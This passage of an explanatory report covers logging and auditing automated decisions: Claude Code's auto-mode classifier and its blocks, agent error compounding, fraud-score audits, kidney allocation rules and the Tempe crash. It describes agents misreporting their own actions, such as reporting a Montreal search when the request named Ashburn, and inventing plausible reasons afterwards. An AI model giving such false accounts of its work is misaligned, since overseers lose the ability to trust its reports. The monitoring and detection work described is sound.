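| Approving classifier | its version, its instructions, the text it received, its verdict, any score | the score and the threshold, if it returns only a verdict |

### When Claude Code acts without asking

Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, uses all three. It originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That announcement introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews actions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the announcement to 24 March 2026. Auto mode is now the default starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

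In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user first. If no rule matches, it reads files and edits those in the project's folder without asking, except for certain protected files and the first read outside the folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier lets the agent install the software packages that a project lists. The many actions it blocks include running code straight after downloading it, deploying to a live service and sending sensitive data elsewhere.

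The user's settings file doesn't always show which rules are in force. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python command, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. A record of an action therefore needs to include the session's mode as well as the rules.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from uploading changes to a shared repository. The classifier rereads the conversation before each decision, and Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule, so the limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. An investigator who later found "don't push" in a full copy of the conversation could wrongly conclude that the classifier had ignored it.

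The record should also include the text the classifier received, which can differ from what the agent saw. When Claude Code itself calls the classifier, it sends the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's actions. It leaves out the results of those actions so that hostile text in a file or on a web page can't influence the classifier directly.

Claude Code also has numerical thresholds, but they apply to the number of blocked actions. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't explain the choice of 3 and 20, which users can't change. If a run has no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent continues its task.

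Claude Code denies an action if the server that reviews actions returns no verdict. In Stripe's example, by contrast, an unscored payment goes ahead.

Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but the list leaves out blocks caused by some failed checks. In most sessions, the agent receives the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no written explanation. Claude Code also keeps session transcripts, and by default the classifier blocks the agent from writing to them. An optional debug log can show which model the classifier used.

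To reconstruct a verdict months later, a company would also need to know the version of Claude Code, because new versions add rules. A command prints the current rules, so the company can save a dated copy. The company would also need to know which model reviewed the action. It appeared to be Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, according to Willison, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The company would need its own list of trusted repositories and services too. The classifier initially trusts only the project's folder and the repository addresses configured for it, according to Anthropic, so adding a storage service to the list can change a verdict even if the rules and the model stay the same.

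### How errors add up over twenty steps

Suppose each of the complaints agent's twenty steps is 98% likely to be right, and the agent must ask whenever that figure falls below 95%. It never asks. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

About one complaint in three would contain an error, and no person would have looked at any of the complaints. The rule would also allow twenty steps at exactly 95% each, which gives a 36% chance that all twenty are correct. If the 95% threshold applied to the running product of the step probabilities instead, the agent would have to ask a person at the third step, where the product falls to 94%. To have a 95% chance of completing twenty steps without an error, the agent would need to be 99.74% reliable at each one.

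An agent's errors are often not independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. The probability that the whole task succeeds therefore can't be calculated from the probabilities of the single steps alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and one coin toss decides whether each succeeds. If both steps succeed only on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so multiplying the probabilities gives 25%, which is wrong even though the probability for each step is perfectly calibrated.

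For two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact result depends on the correlation r between their outcomes:

chance that both are right = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If each of two steps is right for 98% of complaints, both are right for 96% of complaints when the correlation between their errors is 0, 97% when it is 0.5, and 98% when it is 1. Over twenty steps, the share of complaints handled without error can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 98% if all the errors occur in the same 2% of complaints, perhaps because the agent misread those complaints at the start. It is 60% if the agent never makes more than one error on the same complaint, because each step then goes wrong on a different 2% of them.

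Multiplying step confidences is always correct when each one is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. If that chance is 98% at each step, the product, 67%, is the chance that every step is right, whether or not the errors are independent. A stored step confidence should therefore come with a note of which probability it represents.

The calculation also assumes that a single error ruins the result. If the agent corrected half of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors would be 1% per step, and 82% of complaints would end with the correct result.

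Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying the separate probabilities underestimated the chance that every step would succeed. The evidence from chains of questions was weaker. They found a small correlation in one of four set-ups, and its margin of error barely excluded zero.

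This kind of dependence makes the product too low, but overconfidence makes it too high. If the agent claims 98% at each step but is right only 95% of the time, the product after 20 steps is 67%, when the true figure, assuming independence, is 36%. In tests with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a simple estimate based on the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. They propose checking calibration separately at several points in a run. After steps 5, 10 and 15, the bank could store the estimated chance that the whole complaint will end correctly, then compare each set of estimates with the outcomes.

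Other methods track how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. *UProp* (2025) divides the uncertainty at each step into a part that comes from the current situation and a part inherited from earlier decisions. SAUP weights steps differently depending on the situation. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), weights inspired by SAUP beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 comparisons, but this was not a faithful test of SAUP.

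*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that UProp and SAUP rely on repeated samples, token probabilities or past runs with known outcomes. A company that rents its model often has none of these. The company can instead have the agent write its confidence, and the reason for it, into the history the agent reads before its next step. This needs no extra model calls and records the confidence at the point where the agent used it.

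Even if the agent's probabilities are accurate, when it should ask also depends on the costs of asking and of a mistake. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Suppose asking a member of staff costs the bank 5, as a payment review does, and staff always catch the error. If sending the customer's payment history to a stranger would cost 1,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong address exceeds 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%, so being 98% sure isn't enough. If opening the wrong file costs only 1, asking is never worthwhile. With a 95% threshold for every step, the agent would send some emails it should have asked about and ask about files when it should just open them.

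### Four types of system compared

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how much evidence four types of system produce "by construction", meaning without added logging or analysis. It rates each type on the six groups of fields in Solozobov's Decision Event Schema.

| Evidence | Rules only | Model with rules | Model with human review | Multi-agent system |
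| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision context | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Decision logic | yes | yes | yes | opaque |
| Decision boundary | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Quality indicators | yes | partly | partly | opaque |
| Overrides and escalation | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Times, sequence and hashes | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Score | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

"Partly" means that obtaining the evidence requires extra logging, analysis or manual work. "No" means that the system's design makes the evidence impossible to obtain, and "opaque" means that the evidence exists inside the system but nobody can extract it. The score is the number of "yes" ratings divided by six. The bank's fraud system is a model with rules, so it scores 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. A model with human review scores lower because its reviewers use their own judgement about when to intervene, whereas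 a rule shows which limit the case crossed. If "partly" counted as half, the scores would be 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, and the order would not change.

Solozobov assigned all 24 ratings himself, by reasoning about each type of system rather than examining real logs. Another person might rate some of them differently. For example, the ratings for "decision boundary" concern the line between outcomes, such as a threshold, but his summary of the schema uses the term for links between systems. He later writes that the schema partly supports such links for agents, so under the second definition the "no" for multi-agent systems could become "partly".

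The zero rating is a reasonable warning to a company that installs a multi-agent system without planning its logs, but it is too low as an estimate of what the company could record. Solozobov scores logs of prompts, tool calls and permission decisions as "partly" at most if somebody had to add them, however common such logging is. The rating also applies only to systems in which one agent splits up a task and delegates the parts to others. Solozobov excludes simpler single agents, so the rating may not cover the bank's complaints agent if it works alone.

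Claude Code's documented behaviour suggests that even some ratings for delegating agents are too low. Solozobov considers override evidence impossible for these agents because no defined limits on authority carry over from one agent to the next. But when an agent in Claude Code delegates a task in auto mode, a classifier checks the task first, applies the same rules to the second agent's actions, and reviews the work before the first agent reads the report. A company could log these checks, which would change the rating for override evidence from "no" to "partly". The official score would still be 0.00, but the score with half points would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. If the transcripts Claude Code keeps by default also justified a "yes" for decision context, the official score would be 0.17, the same as for a model with human review.

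The low rating is easier to defend when it concerns the reasons behind an action. A log can show that the agent sent an email without showing why it was allowed to, and a language model may act differently when given the same input again. Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits on its authority and the constraints it checked. He expects this to raise four of the six groups to "partly", or keep them there with better evidence, but to raise none to "yes". The proposal works only if every agent supplies this information, and a model run by an outside company may not.

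### Keeping confidence in separate parts

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a software layer that controls what agents may do and records the evidence for each decision. In the paper's example, AOS keeps eight confidence values instead of one.

| Component | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Clarity of the task | 0.96 |
| Adequacy of the context | 0.88 |
| Quality of the data | 0.86 |
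| Calibration of the model | 0.84 |
| Evidence about the chosen tool or service | 0.93 |
| Certainty about the policy | 1.00 |
| Checks during execution | 0.91 |
| Freshness of the information | 0.95 |

In the example, AOS proceeds with a warning because the values for the data and the model are below a warning threshold, which the example record doesn't give. If the same threshold applies to all eight components, it must be above 0.86 and no higher than 0.88, since the context didn't trigger the warning. The record should state the threshold so that readers don't have to infer it.

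When a decision needs one combined figure, Sharma and Shah suggest a weighted geometric mean, which raises each value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, the eight values above give 0.91. If the value for the model fell to 0.10, the geometric mean would be 0.70, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary average. The low value reduces the geometric mean more, but someone who saw only 0.70 still wouldn't know that the model was almost certainly unreliable.

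Sharma and Shah warn that two components based on the same evidence count it twice. They also want to keep the confidence for each step, because a simple product over many steps can be too low or too high. AOS then assesses the risk and whether the action is reversible. It can proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, switch to another provider, ask a person or stop.

The paper assesses AOS by argument and reports no test results. Its values are illustrative, and a planned document is supposed to set out the detailed rules for combining them. A component value of 0.84, like the bank's raw score of 0.80, is hard to interpret without calibration.

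### Checking the agent's account of its actions

An agent can also misreport what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes Agent Execution Records to detect this. At each step, the agent writes down what it intended, which tools it used, what it observed, and what it concluded. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a database failure rules out a problem with the network address, finds that one of three servers isn't accepting connections, and changes its plan. It then concludes that the server ran out of memory. The record links the new plan to the step that prompted it.

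Three separate programs record the agent's tool requests, shell commands and file changes in logs that the agent can't alter. After the run, another program compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. The comparison can reveal actions that the agent left out or invented, and inputs that it reported wrongly. In one case Vispute and Kadam describe, an agent reports searching in the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. At the bank, the agent might write that it had asked the merchant about the sale when the logs contain no such message.

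A fidelity score of 1 means that the agent described its actions correctly, but its stated reasons may still be false. An agent can make the same check for different reasons in two runs, and it can make up a plausible reason afterwards. The example steps also don't include a confidence value or the rule or threshold that allowed each action. The bank would have to add these fields to explain why the agent emailed the customer without asking.

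Vispute and Kadam have a preliminary deployment with one agent that investigates technical failures, but they report no fidelity scores from it. They estimate that storing a simplified ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 KB, compared with about 560 KB for saving the agent's accumulated state at every step. Their planned evaluation includes rerunning 50 recorded incidents with a different prompt and asking experts whether the stated intent was correct in 50 randomly chosen steps.

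## What an auditor can test with the record

With the records of many payments, an auditor can check whether the bank followed its policy and whether the policy was good. Suppose the auditor examines 10,000 payments decided under P-17, which allowed payments scoring below 0.028 and blocked those scoring 0.75 or more.

| Action | Payments | What the auditor finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blocked automatically | 300 | 180 frauds and 120 legitimate payments, according to the cardholders |
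| sent to review | 700 | the reviewers' decisions |
| allowed | 9,000 | 4 frauds in a random sample of 900 |

About 260 of the blocked payments scored around 0.80, and the other 40 scored around 0.90.

### Replay and calibration

In a *replay*, the auditor reruns a past case through the recorded model and policy versions to see whether the same action results. For the payment blocked at 14:02, the stored inputs and model 4.1 should give 0.80, and P-17 should turn this into a block. If the replay gives 0.70 and a review, the stored inputs, model or policy aren't the ones the bank used, or there was a software error.

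Getting the same result when replaying a decision shows only that the software was consistent. Solozobov points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the system had the right data or whether the model suited its purpose.

The next test compares scores with outcomes. If their scores were accurate probabilities, about 244 of the 300 blocked payments would be fraudulent, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 13. The auditor finds 180 fraudulent payments, so the model overestimates the risk at high scores, as the bank's calibration table also showed.

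The sample of allowed payments is less informative. It contained four frauds in 900 payments, a rate that implies 40 among all 9,000, but with so few frauds the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 102. If the 9,000 payments scored 0.01 on average, the model predicted about 90 frauds, which is within the interval. The sample therefore gives no clear evidence that the low scores are wrong.

### Recomputing the actions under another threshold

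The auditor can work out what each action cost from the costs behind P-17 (20 for a wrongful block, 180 for a missed fraud and 5 for a review). The 120 wrongful blocks cost 2,400, or 8 per blocked payment, while a review would have cost 5. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 9, which is still above 5, so automatic blocking fails the cost test.

The bank may still be right to block some payments automatically. Of the 40 payments that scored around 0.90, 38 were fraudulent, so blocking them cost an average of 1 each. Of the 260 that scored around 0.80, 142 were fraudulent, and blocking them cost an average of about 9 each. With a threshold of 0.85, the bank would have blocked the 40 and reviewed the 260, at a total cost of 1,340 instead of 2,400.

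This calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewing all 300 payments would have saved 900, the cost of five missed frauds, so automatic blocking would have been cheaper if the reviewers had missed more than five of the 180 frauds. Before recommending a higher threshold, the auditor should use the 700 reviewed payments to find out how often reviewers are wrong.

The auditor can test a higher blocking threshold using only the records of blocked payments, but testing a lower one also requires the scores and outcomes of payments that were not blocked. Both calculations assume that fraudsters would have behaved the same way under the new threshold.

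### Comparing groups

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 payments came from customers in one town.

| | Customers from the town | Other customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Blocked | 100 (5%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| Frauds among the blocked payments | 40 | 140 |
| Average cost of a block | 12 | 6 |

The bank blocked the town's customers twice as often, which could be reasonable if they were victims of fraud twice as often. But only 40% of their blocked payments were fraudulent, compared with 70% for everyone else. The bank applied the same threshold to everyone, but if the scores in the two groups were similar, a score of 0.80 overstates the risk much more for the town's customers.

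For this test, the auditor needs to know which group each customer belongs to, in addition to having the records of allowed and reviewed payments. A home address is easy to find, but a bank may have good reasons not to store its customers' ethnicity or religion. Without that information, the auditor can't directly check for discrimination on those grounds.

### Cases just either side of the threshold

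Allowing payments passes the cost test on average because it costs less than reviewing them, which would have cost 5 per payment. Forty missed frauds cost 7,200, or 0.80 per allowed payment, and 102 would cost about 2 per payment.

That average is low mainly because thousands of the payments carried almost no risk. Suppose 200 of them scored just under 0.028, and 5% of those were fraudulent. Allowing them cost 9 each on average, so the bank should have reviewed them. The estimated 40 frauds already include these ten, so the problem doesn't show in the overall average. The random sample of 900 would contain only about 20 of these payments, with a 36% chance that none of the 20 would be fraudulent.

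The auditor therefore needs a separate sample of payments from just below the threshold. Allowing these payments is cheaper than reviewing them if fewer than 2.8% are fraudulent. To show with 95% confidence that the fraud rate is below that level, the auditor would need a sample of about 107 with no fraud. Because such an audit picks some payments more often than others, the auditor also has to record each payment's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Deng keeps the calculation simpler by giving every payment the same known probability of being audited.

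At the upper threshold of 0.75, payments that score 0.74 and 0.76 carry nearly the same risk, but the bank sends the first to a reviewer and blocks the second. An auditor can therefore measure the effect of a block. If 2% of the legitimate customers just below the threshold closed their accounts within three months and 6% of those just above it did, the blocks probably caused most of the difference. The bank could use that result to check its assumed cost of 20 for a wrongful block. An unusual number of scores just below 0.75 could mean that fraudsters have discovered the threshold.

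The next table shows how the tests suffer if the bank leaves something out of its records. "Non-actions" are the payments it didn't block.

| Test | Without the score | Without the threshold | Without non-actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | can compare only the actions | can check the score but not the action | works for the blocked payments |
| Scores against outcomes | fails | works | covers only high scores |
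| Another threshold | fails | works if the record contains the action | works only for a higher threshold |
| Groups | can't compare similar cases | works, but can't show whether the groups had different thresholds | can't calculate the share blocked |
| Cases near the threshold | fails | fails | shows only one side |

An auditor can use a stored policy version to recover a missing threshold if the bank kept that policy. Recovering a missing score is harder because it requires the old model and the exact inputs.

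### Outcomes that the action hides

The count of 180 frauds among the blocked payments is the least certain number in the audit. If the bank allows a fraudulent payment, the customer may notice it on a statement and report it, but if the bank blocks it, no money leaves the account and there is usually nothing to report. The bank's own action therefore determines which true outcomes it can observe, a problem known as *selective labels*.

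The auditor in the example asked all 300 cardholders. Suppose the bank had instead relied on complaints, and only 70 of the 120 legitimate customers had called, while the other 50 used a different card and forgot about the block. An auditor who counted every block without a complaint as a fraud would find 230 frauds and 70 wrongful blocks. Each block would then appear to cost 4.67, and automatic blocking would pass the cost test.

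Asking only some of the cardholders can be enough if the auditor discloses how many were not reached. Suppose the auditor reached 200 of them, who reported 120 frauds and 80 legitimate payments. The average cost per block was 5.33 if the other 100 payments were all fraudulent, and 12 if they were all legitimate. Blocking fails the test in both cases, so the auditor doesn't need to guess what the other cardholders would have said.

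The bank could also find out by letting a random few of these payments through. With a fraud rate of 60%, this would cost 108 per payment on average, compared with 8 for a block, so a phone call is much cheaper. A lender can't find out by phone, because a refused applicant can't say for certain whether she would have repaid. Solozobov mentions hiring, welfare decisions and preventive policing as areas where the outcome of the alternative action may never be known. Complete records in these areas can show how the system decided, but not, for example, whether a rejected job applicant would have done the job well.

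Even observable outcomes take time to arrive. Deng notes that they reach fraud teams through investigations, customer disputes and reversed payments. An auditor who checked the 900 allowed payments after one week might find only one of four frauds. The bank should set a waiting period before the audit and record how old each payment was when somebody last checked its outcome.

Selective labels can also affect the next version of the model. If the bank automatically marks blocked payments as fraud in its training data, the 120 wrongful blocks will train the new model to classify similar payments as fraud. The new model will then appear to be right about them, because the bank based the labels on the old model's decisions.

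### A bad score or a bad threshold

Solozobov describes a system that reviews payments scoring 0.75 or higher. A payment that scores 0.72 goes through without a review and turns out to be fraudulent. In the invented bank, 0.75 is instead the threshold for blocking, and a score of 0.72 would lead to a review.

The fault could lie in the score or in the threshold. Solozobov wants the record to include both, along with the rules the system applied and the circumstances that influenced the threshold. This record is enough to establish what happened, but the auditor also needs the outcomes of many similar payments to identify the fault. Using the invented bank's costs, the auditor might find any of the following.

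| Finding | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 72% of payments with this score were fraudulent | The score was right and the threshold was wrong. Allowing such a payment costs about 130 on average, and a review costs 5. |
| 1% of them were fraudulent | The score was much too high, but allowing the payment was still the cheapest action. This was the one fraud in a hundred. |
| 72% were fraudulent overall, but 95% of those for gift cards, like this one | The model underestimates the risk of gift cards. |
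| With correct inputs, the model gives 0.85 | The inputs were wrong. |

Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would be the wrong response to the fraud in each of these situations, even though it would have sent this payment to a reviewer. In the first, the threshold would still be far too high, because reviews are worth their cost from 0.028 upward. In the second, the change would add reviews that cost more than they save. In the last two, it would leave in place a fault that also affects payments with other scores.

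### A complete record of a wrong decision

Wrong inputs are particularly hard to find afterwards. Solozobov uses the term *cascade of uncertainty* for the way such an error passes through a system and its records. He illustrates its five stages with a fraud system.

1. The system receives incorrect or outdated data, perhaps because a delay has kept a customer's latest payments out of a table. The data are in the right format, so the software accepts them.
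2. The model gives the payment a score of 0.62. With current data, it would have given 0.85. The payment falls below the review threshold and goes through.
3. The record looks exactly like the record of a payment that deserved 0.62. A payment that the system stops usually leads to a review or a complaint, but a missed fraud creates no such file.
4. More frauds get through, while the distribution of scores and the number of reviews stay about the same. Monitoring software sees nothing unusual.
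5. The losses grow until a complaint, an outside audit or a pattern in another system reveals them.

The record of the 0.62 payment can be complete and its hash intact even though the input data was outdated. A replay gives 0.62 again because it uses the same data. To identify the affected payments, the auditor needs their true outcomes and an independent source for the inputs, such as the card network's own list of transactions. Recording the age of each input would also help, but a record can show old data as fresh if the system copied it into a new file.

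The fourth stage doesn't always happen. Solozobov acknowledges that ordinary monitoring detects many data faults. For example, if a table stops updating, the number of customers with no recent payments may suddenly rise. Monitoring misses faults that leave the overall statistics unchanged, such as a mix-up that gives customers each other's histories.

Solozobov argues that the cascade can happen, but he has no measurements of how often it does or how much it costs. He suggests measuring it by checking the true values at each stage. The invented bank is less exposed to his example than his own system is, because the bank sends a payment that scores 0.62 to a reviewer. An input error would have to push the score below 0.028 before the payment went through without review.

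Wrongful blocks can also stay hidden if an auditor looks only at complaints. The bank's customer can call to complain, but Solozobov notes that people who lose welfare payments or gig work because of an automated decision may have no practical way to appeal.

### An audit of rules for allocating kidneys

Checking every past decision takes a lot of work, but an auditor can sometimes check the rules behind those decisions instead. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this on the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors there in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can skip patients to place it faster, but this is unfair to those patients.

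The system in the study estimates the probability that somebody among the first 100 patients will accept a kidney. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order has a cost of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Taking an easily placed kidney out of the order has a cost of 0.5. The system should therefore keep a kidney in the normal order when the probability of early acceptance is at least

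1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Two models supply rules that a person can read, based on features such as the donor's age and test results. Each rule comes with a 99% confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that found a recipient early. A rule can recommend an action only if its whole interval is above or below the threshold of 0.67. An interval from 0.49 to 0.71 contains the threshold, so the rule makes no recommendation. If neither model recommends an action, or if they recommend opposite ones, the system leaves the decision to a person.

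Pollack and colleagues tested this on 21,574 kidneys from past cases. The rules decided 20,181 of them, or 93.5%, and deferred the other 1,393 to people. The researchers asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare the 113 rules behind these decisions with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for 8. A hypothetical policy based on these recommendations would return decisions on 2,710 of the 20,181 kidneys to people. With the original deferrals, people would then decide on about 19% of all the kidneys instead of 6.5%.

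The audit returned a larger share of the less accurate decisions to people. When both models recommended the same action, the system was right about early acceptance for 84.9% of kidneys, and the audit returned 10.0% of these cases. When only one model made a recommendation, the system was right for 57% or 61% of kidneys, depending on the model, and the audit returned 32.4%.

All eight proposed reversals would keep kidneys in the normal order. Six concern donors with high creatinine, which rises in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. One of these rules covers kidneys that score well on a general quality index. Its interval for early acceptance was 16% to 53%, well below the threshold. The agent cited studies suggesting that such kidneys can last as long as others after a transplant, so doctors may have been refusing good organs.

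This reveals something a calibration check can't, because a model can accurately predict that doctors will refuse a kidney even if they are wrong to refuse it. But the reversal only helps if doctors change their behaviour, as Pollack and colleagues acknowledge for one of these rules. If doctors keep refusing such kidneys, offering them in the normal order increases the risk of waste.

The numbers are weak evidence about how well such an audit works. No physician checked the agent's recommendations, and nobody has used the system to allocate a kidney. The agent chose all the literature and developed its own criteria. Its instructions were to prioritize high-creatinine cases, which partly explains why those cases make up six of the eight reversals.

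The data also have selective labels. Pollack and colleagues excluded 16,056 kidneys whose donors' records showed a departure from the normal order, because nobody could observe what would have happened to them in that order. These were probably among the hardest kidneys to place, and the system has to make decisions about kidneys like them. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025, but the test kidneys came from the same mix of years as the training data, so the results don't show how well the rules would work in a later year.

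### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what its software had detected and decided.

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Predicted position or action |
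| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | in the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; the software delays braking |
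| 0.2 | bicycle | the delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The software detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly predicted that she was standing still, although she was walking toward the car's lane. A log with only the final classification, "bicycle", would not have shown this.

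The second fault was in the rules for braking. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more abrupt increase in braking than the software allowed, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert her. If the strongest braking it allowed couldn't prevent the crash, it wouldn't brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

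Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. That is a reason to have a delay, but it doesn't explain why the delay lasted one second rather than half a second. To judge that choice, investigators would need to know how often the delay had prevented needless braking on other drives. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system under development, but it found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

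Other records helped establish what the operator was doing. She told investigators that moments before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her mark notable events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The camera facing her recorded her looking down for most of the last six seconds.

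Investigators could also compare the crash with what other software might have done. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during tests. In the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a different crash or how often it would brake unnecessarily.

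At the time, voluntary federal guidance listed data recording among twelve safety topics for automated vehicles. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since the same year, requires cars to record when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Records of these events would show that a car had braked late, but not the changing classifications or the delay that explained the late braking in Tempe.

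### Judging a decision by its outcome

Readers of the Tempe timeline already know how it ends, which makes the danger seem more obvious than it may have been beforehand. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. The related *outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though the person who made it couldn't have known it would.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that people judge a decision partly by its outcome. Students judged a doctor who had decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The man survived in one version of the story and died in the other. The doctor knew the same facts in both, but the students rated the decision more highly when the man survived.

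A record made at the time of the decision offers some protection against hindsight bias. If the bank's record gives the payment a 0.80 chance of fraud, nobody can later claim that the bank knew it was legitimate. Solozobov lists three requirements for useful evidence. It must be recorded at the time, and it must allow someone to reconstruct the decision and evaluate it.

The record protects less against outcome bias, because an auditor can read the 0.80 and still blame the bank for blocking a genuine payment. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment showed this bias even though they knew the 8% risk. A better safeguard is to have the auditor judge the record and the threshold rationale before learning the outcome. The auditor could still criticise the bank for relying on an uncalibrated model, and that criticism would be equally valid whether the payment was genuine or fraudulent.

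The outcome cannot be hidden from investigators when it is the reason for the investigation, as in Tempe. They can instead compare the case with similar ones that ended well, if the operator kept those records. A bank that examines only complaints has the same problem, since every case its auditors see has already gone wrong. If the bank chooses payments at random, its auditors can also find badly justified blocks that happened to stop a fraud and that nobody would otherwise have questioned.
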